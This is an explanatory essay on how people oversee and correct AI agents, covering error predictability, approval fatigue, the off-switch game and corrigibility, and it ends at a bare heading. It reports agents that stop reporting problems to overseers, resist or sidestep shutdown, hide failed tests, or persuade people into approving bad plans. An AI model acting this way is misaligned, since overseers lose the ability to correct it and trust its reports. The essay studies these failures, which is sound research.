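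A developer can widen the measure to include the reviewer, the exam or the following year, but only for harms that someone has thought of. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine AI agents on the group's total reward, with a time limit on each task. Average scores on 16 benchmarks that the agents had not trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and the share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. In safety tests, the agents still refused almost every harmful action, but in two of three scenarios they became less likely to report problems to the humans overseeing them. Zarov and colleagues suspect this is because training didn't reward reporting, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. They plan to try adding such a reward.

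## How predictability helps a person catch and correct errors

When AI agents became less likely to report problems after training on their group's score, people had to find those problems themselves. Oversight is a person's ability to watch an agent, notice its errors, and stop or correct it. Nobody has time to check everything an agent does, so oversight depends on knowing where to look, which is easier when the agent is predictable.

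### Predictability and legibility

Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what the agent will do, and legibility is how well they can infer the agent's aim from what it does. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that the two can conflict.

When a robot arm reaches for one of two cups standing side by side, a person who knows which cup is the target expects the arm to go straight to it. A straight reach is less helpful to someone who doesn't know the target, because at first the arm could be heading for either cup. If the arm swings out to the right before reaching for the right-hand cup, its route is odd but reveals the target early.

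Dragan and colleagues model the observer as someone who assumes that the robot keeps its costs low, for example by taking short paths. If the observer has no reason to favour either cup beforehand, the probability they give to cup $G$ after seeing part of a movement $\xi$ is

$$P(G \mid \xi) \propto \exp\big(V_G(S) - C(\xi) - V_G(Q)\big)$$

Here $C(\xi)$ is the cost of the movement so far, $S$ is where the arm started, $Q$ is where it is now, and $V_G$ is the lowest cost of getting from a point to the cup. The bigger a detour the movement so far would be on the way to a cup, the less likely the arm is to be reaching for that cup.

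Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the arm starts 5 units from each cup. After it moves 2 units straight towards the right cup, it is 3 units from that cup and 3.3 from the left one, so the observer puts the chance of the right cup at 57%. If the arm instead swings outwards for 2.3 units and ends up 3 units from the right cup and 3.8 from the left, the observer puts the chance at 69%. This path is slightly longer than necessary, which makes it less predictable, but it is more legible because the observer is more confident about the goal.

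This trade has a limit. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), novices watched robot movements designed to depart from the expected path. Moderate departures made the robot's aim significantly clearer, but larger ones confused people and made them less confident about what it was doing.

A person who can tell early which cup a robot arm is reaching for has time to stop it before it takes the wrong one. Knowing what to expect also helps them notice when something is wrong.

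Reliability differs from predictability because it only measures how often the agent gets things right. A translation agent that fails on every idiom may be less reliable than one that makes rare mistakes at random, but the user of the first knows which sentences to check. Repetition doesn't guarantee predictability either, since a robot that makes the same movement all day can still drop a part without warning.

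### How a person finds an agent's errors

To monitor an agent, a person forms a model of when it fails, uses that model to decide what to check, and then accepts the agent's work or takes over.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies the first step with a game in which players decide whether box-like objects are defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer and is right 80% of the time. The player can accept its answer or use a "compute" button that always gives the right one. Accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The true answers are random, so players can't get better at the task itself.

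A player who always accepts earns $0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 16 = 0$ cents per object on average, the same as a player who always computes. The only way to make money is to learn where Marvin fails, for instance on every object that is both blue and square. A player who knows the pattern earns 3.2 cents per object on average. Bansal and colleagues found that people learned the pattern more easily when it involved fewer features and when Marvin failed every time those features appeared, not just sometimes.

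How sure the person should be before accepting depends on what mistakes and checking cost. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, work this out for a person who either accepts the AI's recommendation or does the task alone. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and doing the task costs the person $\lambda$ in time and effort. If the AI is right with probability $p$ and the person with probability $a$, accepting is better when

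$$p - (1-p)\beta \;\geq\; a - (1-a)\beta - \lambda$$

which simplifies to $p \geq a - \lambda/(1+\beta)$. Take a person who is right 80% of the time, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$. They should accept whenever the AI is at least 55% likely to be right, even though they would do better themselves, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. If a mistake costs 5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 72%.

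### A weaker agent in a stronger team

The pattern of an agent's errors can affect how well a team does. Suppose agent A gets 90 out of 100 tasks right, and its 10 errors are scattered, so the person can't tell which tasks to check. Working alone, the person would get only 80 right, so they accept all of A's answers and the team scores 90.

Agent B gets only 85 of 100 tasks right, but all 15 errors fall among 20 tasks that the person can recognise, such as invoices in a foreign currency. The person does those 20 and gets 16 right. B gets the other 80 right, so the team gets 96 right.

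| Agent | What the person does | Agent's right answers | Person's right answers | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| B | Accepts everything | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| B | Takes over the 20 tasks in the group | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| B | Takes over 20 tasks that B would have got right | 65 | 16 | 81 |

The last row shows a person who has misjudged which tasks are in the group. They replace 20 right answers with 16 and leave all of B's errors in place, so the team does worse than B alone. If the person is partly right, so that $k$ of the 20 tasks they take over belong to the group, and B's errors are spread evenly within it, the team scores $81 + 0.75k$ on average. B's team beats A's when $k$ is more than 12, so the person needs only an approximate idea of where B fails.

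The advantage also depends on how much effort the person's 20 tasks take. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the teams are worth nearly the same: $90 - 10 = 80$ for A's and $96 - 4 - 10 = 82$ for B's. If the penalty for each mistake rises to $\beta = 5$, A's team is worth 40 and B's is worth 66.

Predictability is therefore part of the joint outcome whenever a person must correct the agent. A developer who tests each agent alone would choose A, which is the right choice if nobody will correct it. A developer who trains on the team's score would favour B, but only if the partner that stands in for the person during training takes over work as a person would. Training with a self-play copy that never checks its partner does not reward the agent for keeping its errors in one place. The example is a calculation, and experiments on the question are scarce. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports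 that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Updates that move the errors

An update to an agent can make what a person has learned about it out of date. In an example from Bansal and colleagues' 2019 paper, a doctor uses an AI that is 95% accurate at predicting whether patients will return to hospital, and learns over a year that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make the wrong decision for some of them.

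The same can happen to agent B. Suppose an update raises its score from 85 to 90, but its 10 remaining errors now fall outside the 20 tasks the person usually takes over. The person still takes over those 20 and gets 16 right, while B gets 70 of the other 80 right. The team's score falls from 96 to 86 because B's errors are now in tasks the person leaves to it.

Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score to measure how well an update preserves what people have learned. The score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. An update that introduces no new errors scores 1. The update to agent B scores 75/85, or about 0.88, and the team still loses 10 points.

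An experiment with paid online workers tested updates to Marvin, the AI teammate in a game. Each worker judged 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the remaining errors stayed within the old pattern. For example, if Marvin had made errors on objects that were blue and square, it now made them only on those that were also small. For another group, the update introduced errors that the old version didn't make. The first update increased the team's earnings. After the second, teams did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because players had to learn the error pattern again.

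Players in this game learned after every decision whether they were right. A doctor may wait a month to learn whether a patient came back, and would take far longer to notice a change in the pattern.

Ordinary retraining does little to prevent new errors on cases a model used to get right. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) on 200 examples and then again on 5,000, using data on hospital deaths, credit risk and reoffending. More data made every classifier better overall, but the new versions got right between 40% and 76% of the cases that the old versions had handled correctly, a measure called compatibility.

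They propose adding a penalty to training:

$$L_c = L + w\,D$$

$L$ is the usual penalty for wrong or unsure predictions. $D$ is the same penalty, counted only on cases the old classifier got right, and $w$ sets how much those cases matter. With a moderate $w$, the new classifier became noticeably more compatible with the old one and lost little accuracy. Pushing compatibility close to 1 reduced accuracy more.

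### Training for the team's result

In their 2020 paper, Bansal and colleagues train the AI to account for when the person will rely on it. If the person will do every task on which the AI is unsure, the AI's accuracy on those tasks doesn't matter to the team. A classifier could give up some accuracy there to become more accurate and more confident on the tasks the person leaves to it.

They score a classifier by the team's expected utility on each case:

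$$\psi = \begin{cases}(1+\beta)\,h - \beta & \text{if the person accepts}\\ (1+\beta)\,a - \beta - \lambda & \text{if the person does the task}\end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. They started from a classifier trained for accuracy and retrained it to raise $\psi$. The simulated person was always right, a mistake cost as much as a right answer earned, and doing the task cost half as much, so the person accepted whenever the classifier was at least 75% confident.

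The method raised expected utility in 10 of 12 comparisons across six datasets and two kinds of classifier. On an artificial dataset built to show the effect, the simpler classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, while the team's expected utility rose from 0.52 to over 0.6. For predictions of hospital deaths, accuracy hardly changed and expected utility rose by 0.07. The retrained classifiers generally made more confident predictions and were right more often when the person accepted their predictions.

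On one credit-risk dataset, the classifier learned to report low confidence on every case, so the person did all the work. This was sensible because a classifier with 73% accuracy had produced an expected utility of 0.487, while the person working alone would have reached 0.5.

The gains mostly disappeared when Bansal and colleagues counted actual right and wrong decisions. By that measure, the team did worse in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all eight on real data. Expected utility rewards a classifier for being 99% sure of a right answer instead of 80% sure, although the person accepts the answer either way. The training signal again failed to track the result it was meant to measure, even though that result was now the team's own performance.

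No people took part in these experiments either. The simulated person trusted the classifier's confidence completely and accepted confident recommendations without checking them, which Bansal and colleagues call dangerous in real settings. The mathematical argument for training agents to suit the person who corrects them is sound, but this method didn't produce the expected benefit.

### When people stop checking

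The case for agent B assumes that the person keeps checking where they should. People tend to check an automated system less once it has proved dependable, which researchers call automation complacency. In an experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. People noticed far more of its failures when its reliability alternated between high and low than when it stayed constant. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they monitored them well.

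Steady performance seems to have made people less watchful, which is awkward for anyone who wants predictable agents. With agent B, though, a person can safely ignore the 80 tasks outside the group as long as the errors stay inside it. Complacency becomes harmful when errors start appearing outside the group, as they can after an update or when the agent is given a new kind of work.

Coding agents provide more recent evidence. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

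A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

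Anthropic published this study to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. Even so, the human reviewers caught only six commands that the automatic check missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

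The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than errors. But a plan makes the agent's later actions more predictable, and it lets the user make one considered decision instead of dozens of quick ones about permission requests. The rejections suggest that people do check an agent when it gives them something worth reading while changing course is still easy.

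### Predictable mistakes and surprising good moves

Knowing where an agent fails doesn't help a person correct its errors unless the person can do better. Agent B gets 5 of its 20 difficult tasks right, so a person who would also get 5 right gains nothing by taking over. To match agent A's 90, the person has to get at least 10 right. Some predictable errors are easy to fix, like those of a kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high. But if an agent consistently fails to diagnose a disease that the doctor can't diagnose either, the doctor can only use that knowledge to seek help from someone else.

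A more basic objection is that an unfamiliar move can be the best one, like AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. A cautious partner with the power to overrule AlphaGo would probably have blocked the move, which helped win the game.

In the fourth game, AlphaGo answered a strong move by Lee with several strange ones. These really were mistakes, and it lost. So the strangeness of a move doesn't tell a person whether to step in. Suppose a surprising move turns out to be brilliant with probability $p$, and then gains $G$, while otherwise it costs $L$. Letting it stand pays only if

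$$p\,G > (1-p)\,L$$

If one surprising move in ten is brilliant and the rest are mistakes, allowing surprising moves is worthwhile on average only when the gain from a brilliant move, $G$, is more than nine times the loss from a mistake, $L$. In Go, the worst outcome is a lost game, but an agent with access to a company's database could delete it, so a person would need very good reasons to let it run a command they don't understand.

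A person can sometimes test an agent's action before it takes effect, for instance by running a command on a copy of the database. The action then doesn't need to be predictable, because the person can judge the result. Where no such test is possible, insisting on predictable actions means giving up some brilliant but surprising ones. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would accept that loss. As Tong (2026) recounts in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Shneiderman wants developers to stop imagining AI as a teammate and build "supertools" that give predictable results and leave people in control.

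### How people supervise agents now

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched experienced players work with AI agents in two trivia tournaments. Nine teams, with 23 players in total, chose partners from 16 agents, whose strengths they had to discover by playing. On one type of question, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and gave a final answer.

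The players rarely overruled the agents. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers, and even players who were highly confident in their own answer kept it only 38% of the time.

This served the teams well, though it could look like complacency. The players' first answers were right 43% of the time and a randomly chosen AI's 59%, while the final answers were right 82% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to follow would have been right only 78% of the time. Players gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of cases and failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9%.

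Players' mistakes clustered where the agents gave misleading signals. When one agent agreed with their wrong answer, players missed the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time. Confidence scores were almost useless for choosing between answers, because 90% from one agent didn't mean the same as 90% from another. Players were also drawn to explanations that quoted the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign of a right answer.

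With practice, the players learned which AI to trust. When the two AIs disagreed, players' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. On another type of question, agents could answer on their own, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Players could mute agents on these questions, and did so up to 30% more often on topics where the agents were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than they should have, often after the agent had already lost points.

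These players were doing what the person does with agent B, and their success shows that people can learn an agent's weak areas within a few hours. But the conditions were favourable, because the question writers had targeted known weaknesses of AI, which probably made failures easier to recognise, and the agents ran on older models such as GPT-4.1. In other settings, people's corrections often do harm. Tong reviews evidence that human-AI teams tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgements and decisions, as the team with B does when the person misjudges B's group.

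Programmers also seem to change how they supervise an agent as they get to know it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next.)

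Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These results fit the idea that people learn where an agent needs them, but the data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have supervised differently from the start, and Claude classified the reasons for interrupting without researchers reading the sessions.

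The agent can also point out what needs the person's attention. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions show the person where the agent is unsure, which helps if it is unsure in the right places. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Cursor's agent learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits, so questions can also be a way to avoid work.

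People can also hand over a decision without noticing any error to correct. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis that involved choices with more than one reasonable answer. Anthropic randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time, so their agreement can't simply reflect what they already thought. An analyst who knew from experience that an agent tended to, say, drop unusual data points could allow for it. In this trial, the random assignment meant that past experience with Claude Code couldn't have told the analysts which option it would favour.

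## When an agent should defer to its human partner

A person who spots an agent's mistake can correct it only if the agent lets them. Deference is an agent's readiness to let a person's decision override its own, and it depends partly on what the agent maximises.

Suppose a cooking agent is certain that its goal is to maximise the number of dishes delivered, and its partner stops it from serving onion soup to someone with an allergy. The agent counts this only as one dish fewer, so it would do better by its own measure if it could avoid being stopped. It doesn't need a survival instinct to have this incentive. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that is unsure what its partner wants can instead treat the interruption as a sign that this delivery was probably a bad idea.

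### Assistance games

The Minecraft assistant that infers a house plan from its partner's actions is playing an assistance game, in which the two share a reward that depends on a goal $\theta$ only the person can see. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced these games in 2014 under the name "hidden-goal" problems, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gave them the form that most later work uses. The agent maximises

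$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

This looks like the shared reward for a team in Overcooked, except that it averages over every goal the person might have. Each action the person takes changes how likely the agent should think each goal is, so watching the person has value in itself.

In the best joint strategy, the person chooses actions partly to show what they want, and the agent reads them that way, much as good Hanabi players read hints. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), finding such a strategy still takes too much computation to do while the agent is working, and the paper gives an exact method only for problems where the agent can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. Most earlier experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as which gemstones to collect in a small grid. The Minecraft assistant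 that Laidlaw and colleagues trained faces about $10^{400}$ possible goals, so approximate methods can handle much larger problems.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the question of deference to one decision. The agent is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. The person knows $U$, and the agent knows only how likely each value is. The agent moves first and has three options:

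- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields $U$.
- It can tell the person what it plans to do and wait. The person then allows the action, which yields $U$, or switches the agent off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4.

| Agent's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
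|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | +10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who always judges rightly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to wait as the difference between waiting and the better of the other two options:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

Here $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. In the example, $\Delta$ is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8, which is the average loss the person prevents (40% of 12).

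Waiting helps because the person's choice depends on the action's value. If the agent were instead switched off at random half the time, waiting would yield only 0.6 on average, half of the 1.2 from acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person who always judges rightly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even an agent that is 99% sure of the +10 gains a little, since waiting yields 9.9 on average and acting alone yields 9.78.

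An agent that is 100% certain gains nothing by deferring. If it is certain that an action is worth +10, it expects 10 whether it acts on its own or defers to a perfect judge, and it loses something on average by deferring to anyone who might wrongly stop it. The cooking agent with its count of dishes is in this position. Even if its goal were to help, it would be hard to correct as long as it had no doubt about what helping meant.

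### People who make mistakes

Real people misjudge. If the person gets the decision wrong with probability $p$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields

$$0.6(1-p)\times 10 - 0.4p \times 12 = 6 - 10.8p$$

This beats acting alone when $p$ is below about 0.44, so the agent should wait even for someone who is wrong 40% of the time. That seems surprisingly generous, but it holds because the agent itself knows so little.

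For an action that is good with probability $g$, gains $G$ if good and loses $L$ if bad, and that is worth taking alone on average, the agent should wait when

$$p < \frac{(1-g)L}{gG + (1-g)L}$$

If the payoffs stay at +10 and −12 but the agent is 99% sure, the limit on $p$ drops from 44% to about 1.2%, and few people judge that well. If the bad outcome has a payoff of −500 instead of −12, the limit rises to about 34%. A confident agent should therefore still defer to fallible people when a mistake would do great harm. This assumes that the agent's confidence is justified. An agent that is 99% sure but right 60% of the time would override people it should defer to.

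Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make costly mistakes less often than trivial ones:

$$\pi^H(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\tau}}$$

A larger $\tau$ means a more erratic person. At $\tau = 5$, the person in the example would wrongly stop the good action 12% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 8% of the time, and waiting would yield about 4.9. The paper also gives a case where deference is plainly wrong. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone has quite good information about what it should do, and the toddler does not, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

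Making an agent very unsure of itself can make it less useful. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent received an imperfect signal of what each customer wanted. It produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the signal justified. Making it doubt the signal more gave it a stronger incentive to defer but lowered the value it produced, especially when it had more actions to choose from. An agent that ignores what it knows proposes the wrong action, and the person can only refuse it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff between an agent's incentive to defer and the value it produces.

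The game also ignores the time and attention that each request takes from the person. If that loss is $c$, the agent in the first example should ask a perfect judge only when $c$ is below 4.8, and the agent that is 99% sure should do so only when $c$ is below 0.12. Too many requests can also raise $p$, as happened with the Claude Code testers who refused fewer dangerous commands after answering dozens of prompts.

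### What obedience costs

Often a person does more than approve or refuse. They tell the agent what to do. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order $o$ at every step and decides whether to follow it. They measure what it gains by using its own judgement as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s, a^R) - R(s, o)\big]$$

where $a^R$ is the action it takes. A robot that always obeys scores exactly zero, because it can never do better than its owner's orders. A robot that learns its owner's preferences from past orders and acts on them can. Suppose someone has ordered decaf every evening for months and tonight presses the button for regular coffee. The robot can reasonably treat this as a slip.

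Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that learns what a person wants and uses its own judgement about when to obey never does worse on average than an obedient one, provided its model of the person is accurate. Always obeying is optimal only if the person never errs. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when the order is the right one. In their simulations, the more erratic the person was, the more the robot eventually gained by using its own judgement, but the longer it took to learn what the person wanted.

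When an agent's model is accurate, guaranteeing any amount of obedience makes joint outcomes worse, but this result depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a delivery robot knows only the speed and cost of three routes. One is fast and cheap, one is slow and expensive, and one is exactly halfway between them in both speed and cost. Its owner orders the middle route because it avoids a school, which the robot's model leaves out. Nothing in that model could make the middle route the best. If the owner likes speed and low cost, the first route is better, and if they dislike both, the slow one is. The robot therefore concludes that the order is a mistake and drives past the school.

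In the simulations, robots whose models left out something people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary at first but still learned to do well. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err toward including too many considerations rather than too few.

They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders even if it disagrees with them. For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were all it knew about the person. With a sound model, the two actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the robot treats its model as incomplete and keeps obeying. With this check, the robot did better than an unchecked one when its model was incomplete, and no worse when it was complete.

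The people in these simulations were programs that made random mistakes, and Milli and colleagues note that real people's errors don't follow such a simple pattern. For now, they recommend that designers err on the side of obedience.

### An agent with the wrong model of its partner

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2017) objects that an agent's uncertainty protects people only against errors that its designer thought to include. Carey imagines an agent choosing between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the agent to count the −50 as +54, and the agent doesn't know that this is possible.

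The agent then causes a disaster in 5% of cases, when it is faulty and the risky action is harmful. These cases alone reduce the average payoff by 2.5, more than the person could win in the remaining cases. Telling the agent to stop doesn't help, because the faulty agent calculates that the risky action is best whatever the person wants, and so treats the instruction as one of the person's rare mistakes. The agent is still learning from human decisions, as an assistance game requires, but it can't learn from them that it should stop.

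Carey then compares several ways of repairing the design.

| Design | What a faulty agent does | Average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from instructions but decides for itself | Ignores the instruction to stop | Negative |
| Programmed always to stop when told | Stops | Up to 0.9 |
| The same, but the agent can avoid situations where a person could stop it | Avoids them | Negative |
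| Programmed to stop, with a large reward for stopping | Stops, but so does an agent with no fault | 0 |
| Programmed to stop, with a reward equal to what it expected from continuing | Stops if avoiding the switch costs it anything, and avoids the switch if that pays even slightly | Positive or negative |

The 0.9 comes from a cautious strategy, in which the person always orders the safe action first and then tells the agent to stop. The person gets 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one.

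These cases match four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015 for a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction. It should stop when someone presses the shutdown button, have no reason to prevent them from pressing it, have no reason to press it itself, and build other agents only if they also meet these conditions. None of Carey's designs meets all four reliably. Carey argues for agents that stop even when much of their programming is wrong. For instance, one small, carefully checked component could handle the shutdown button. The safeguard with ten orders doesn't provide this, since it catches one kind of error and leaves the agent just as resistant to correction of others.

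Carey chose numbers that make the faulty agent disastrous, and nobody knows how often real training produces a fault like this. The argument holds even if such faults are rare. An off switch is for cases where everything else has failed, so a guarantee that holds only when the agent's values are nearly right is missing when people most need it.

### When the agent knows more than the person

In the off-switch game, the person has all the information that matters. In practice, agents often have information that their partners lack. A coding agent, for example, may have read thousands of files that its partner hasn't opened.

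Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that this can remove the incentive to defer even when the person reasons perfectly and both want the same thing. In their example, an agent has some code for deleting files. The code is equally likely to suit an old operating system or a new one. The agent can see which kind of code it has, and the person can see which system the computer runs. Running the code gives these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

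| Computer's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person can't tell whether the code is old or new. Their best policy is to refuse on an old system and agree on a new one, which yields 1 on average. The pair does better if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person then knows that any request is about new code, and the average rises to 1.75. This is the pair's best plan, and it leaves the person out of the decision in half of all cases.

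Letting the agent say which code it has would fix this example, since the person could then choose correctly every time and get 2 on average. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can tell the person everything it knows can always defer without loss. But giving the person only somewhat more information, or letting the agent send only short messages, can make the agent defer less under the best plan. If the agent already knows everything the person knows, the best plan never requires it to ask.

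This is a more serious problem for an agent trained on joint outcomes than a bad score, because the score here is exactly right and maximising it still sometimes means bypassing the person. A developer who wants people to have the final say in every case has to value that for its own sake and accept a lower score in cases like the file deletion. This can be sensible, because nobody can be sure that a real agent's score is exactly right or that the agent is as well informed as it seems.

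### An agent that shapes the decision it defers to

Deference also assumes that the person's decision is their own. In the first example, suppose the agent always waits for permission but describes its plans so attractively that the person approves a share $m$ of the bad ones. Waiting then yields

$$6 - 4.8m$$

When $m$ reaches 1, the person goes through every step of oversight but prevents nothing, so the value is 1.2, the same as if the agent had never asked.

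Whether an agent has a reason to do this depends on what it maximises. An agent that maximises the person's true payoff would lose the 4.8 too. But if each approval earns a reward of 1, honest requests earn 0.6 on average, because the person turns down the bad plans, while persuasive ones earn up to 1. An agent trained this way could ask permission for everything and still become steadily harder to correct. The models that learned to convince evaluators of wrong answers show that training can push in this direction, at least when the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

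A better objective reduces the problem but does not remove it. Garber and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Scott Emmons and others that even in assistance games, an agent can have reason to tamper with what a person sees if the person can see only part of what is going on. The agent does this to improve the pair's result, for example by hiding a distracting detail, and not to mislead the person.

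### Accepting correction and seeking approval

Seeking approval and accepting correction are different properties, though people who argue about training on approval often treat them as the same. An agent seeks approval if it acts to make people respond well to it. It accepts correction if it lets a person's decision change what it does, even when that lowers its reward, and doesn't try to prevent such decisions.

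A flattering coding agent might agree with every suggestion, praise its own work and leave failed tests out of its summary. Its user likes it and never asks it to stop, but if they ask for the full test log, it gives them another cheerful summary instead. A blunter agent, told to halt a database update halfway, might reply that stopping now will leave the tables inconsistent and that ten more minutes would be safer, and then halt. Its user may be annoyed, but the agent gave them the facts and did what they asked.

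The best argument for approval here is that the two properties overlap. People dislike partners that ignore them, as the Hanabi player did when their hints went unused, so training on ratings should discourage an agent from openly refusing an order. Developers can also reward deference directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's proposal to reward deference in training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. This could make corrigibility a stable state that training keeps returning to, and it doesn't depend on the agent reasoning perfectly about its own uncertainty. The same paper calls corrigibility the strongest reply to its argument, and notes that the off-switch result weakens when the person is irrational or the agent is overconfident.

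Rewarding deference is narrower than rewarding approval, because a rater can reward an agent for stopping when told to without rewarding it for being agreeable. But raters can still reward only what they see, so an agent that stops on command will score well even if it never mentions the problems that would have led someone to stop it. Developers therefore need to test both whether an agent stops and whether it discloses problems. For example, they can tell it to stop when it has nearly finished a task, and ask it for records that would reveal its mistakes.

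### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts some of this into law for "high-risk" AI systems. Its rule on human oversight, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse the system's output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

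The rule does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation published on EUR-Lex postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The stated reasons were late technical standards and late national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms both dates and reports that only one of the awaited standards had appeared by then. Systems on the market before these dates generally do not have to meet the new rules unless their design changes significantly.

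In the off-switch game's terms, the stop button guarantees that the person's decision takes effect, and the provisions on understanding and automation bias are meant to lower $p$. The rule leaves developers free to train on ratings, results or anything else. An agent that stopped when told but hid its errors might still breach the requirement that people can oversee it effectively, though regulators would have to show that. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses too much on providers and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. Many AI teammates, including most game partners and probably most coding assistants, fall outside the high-risk category.

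### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

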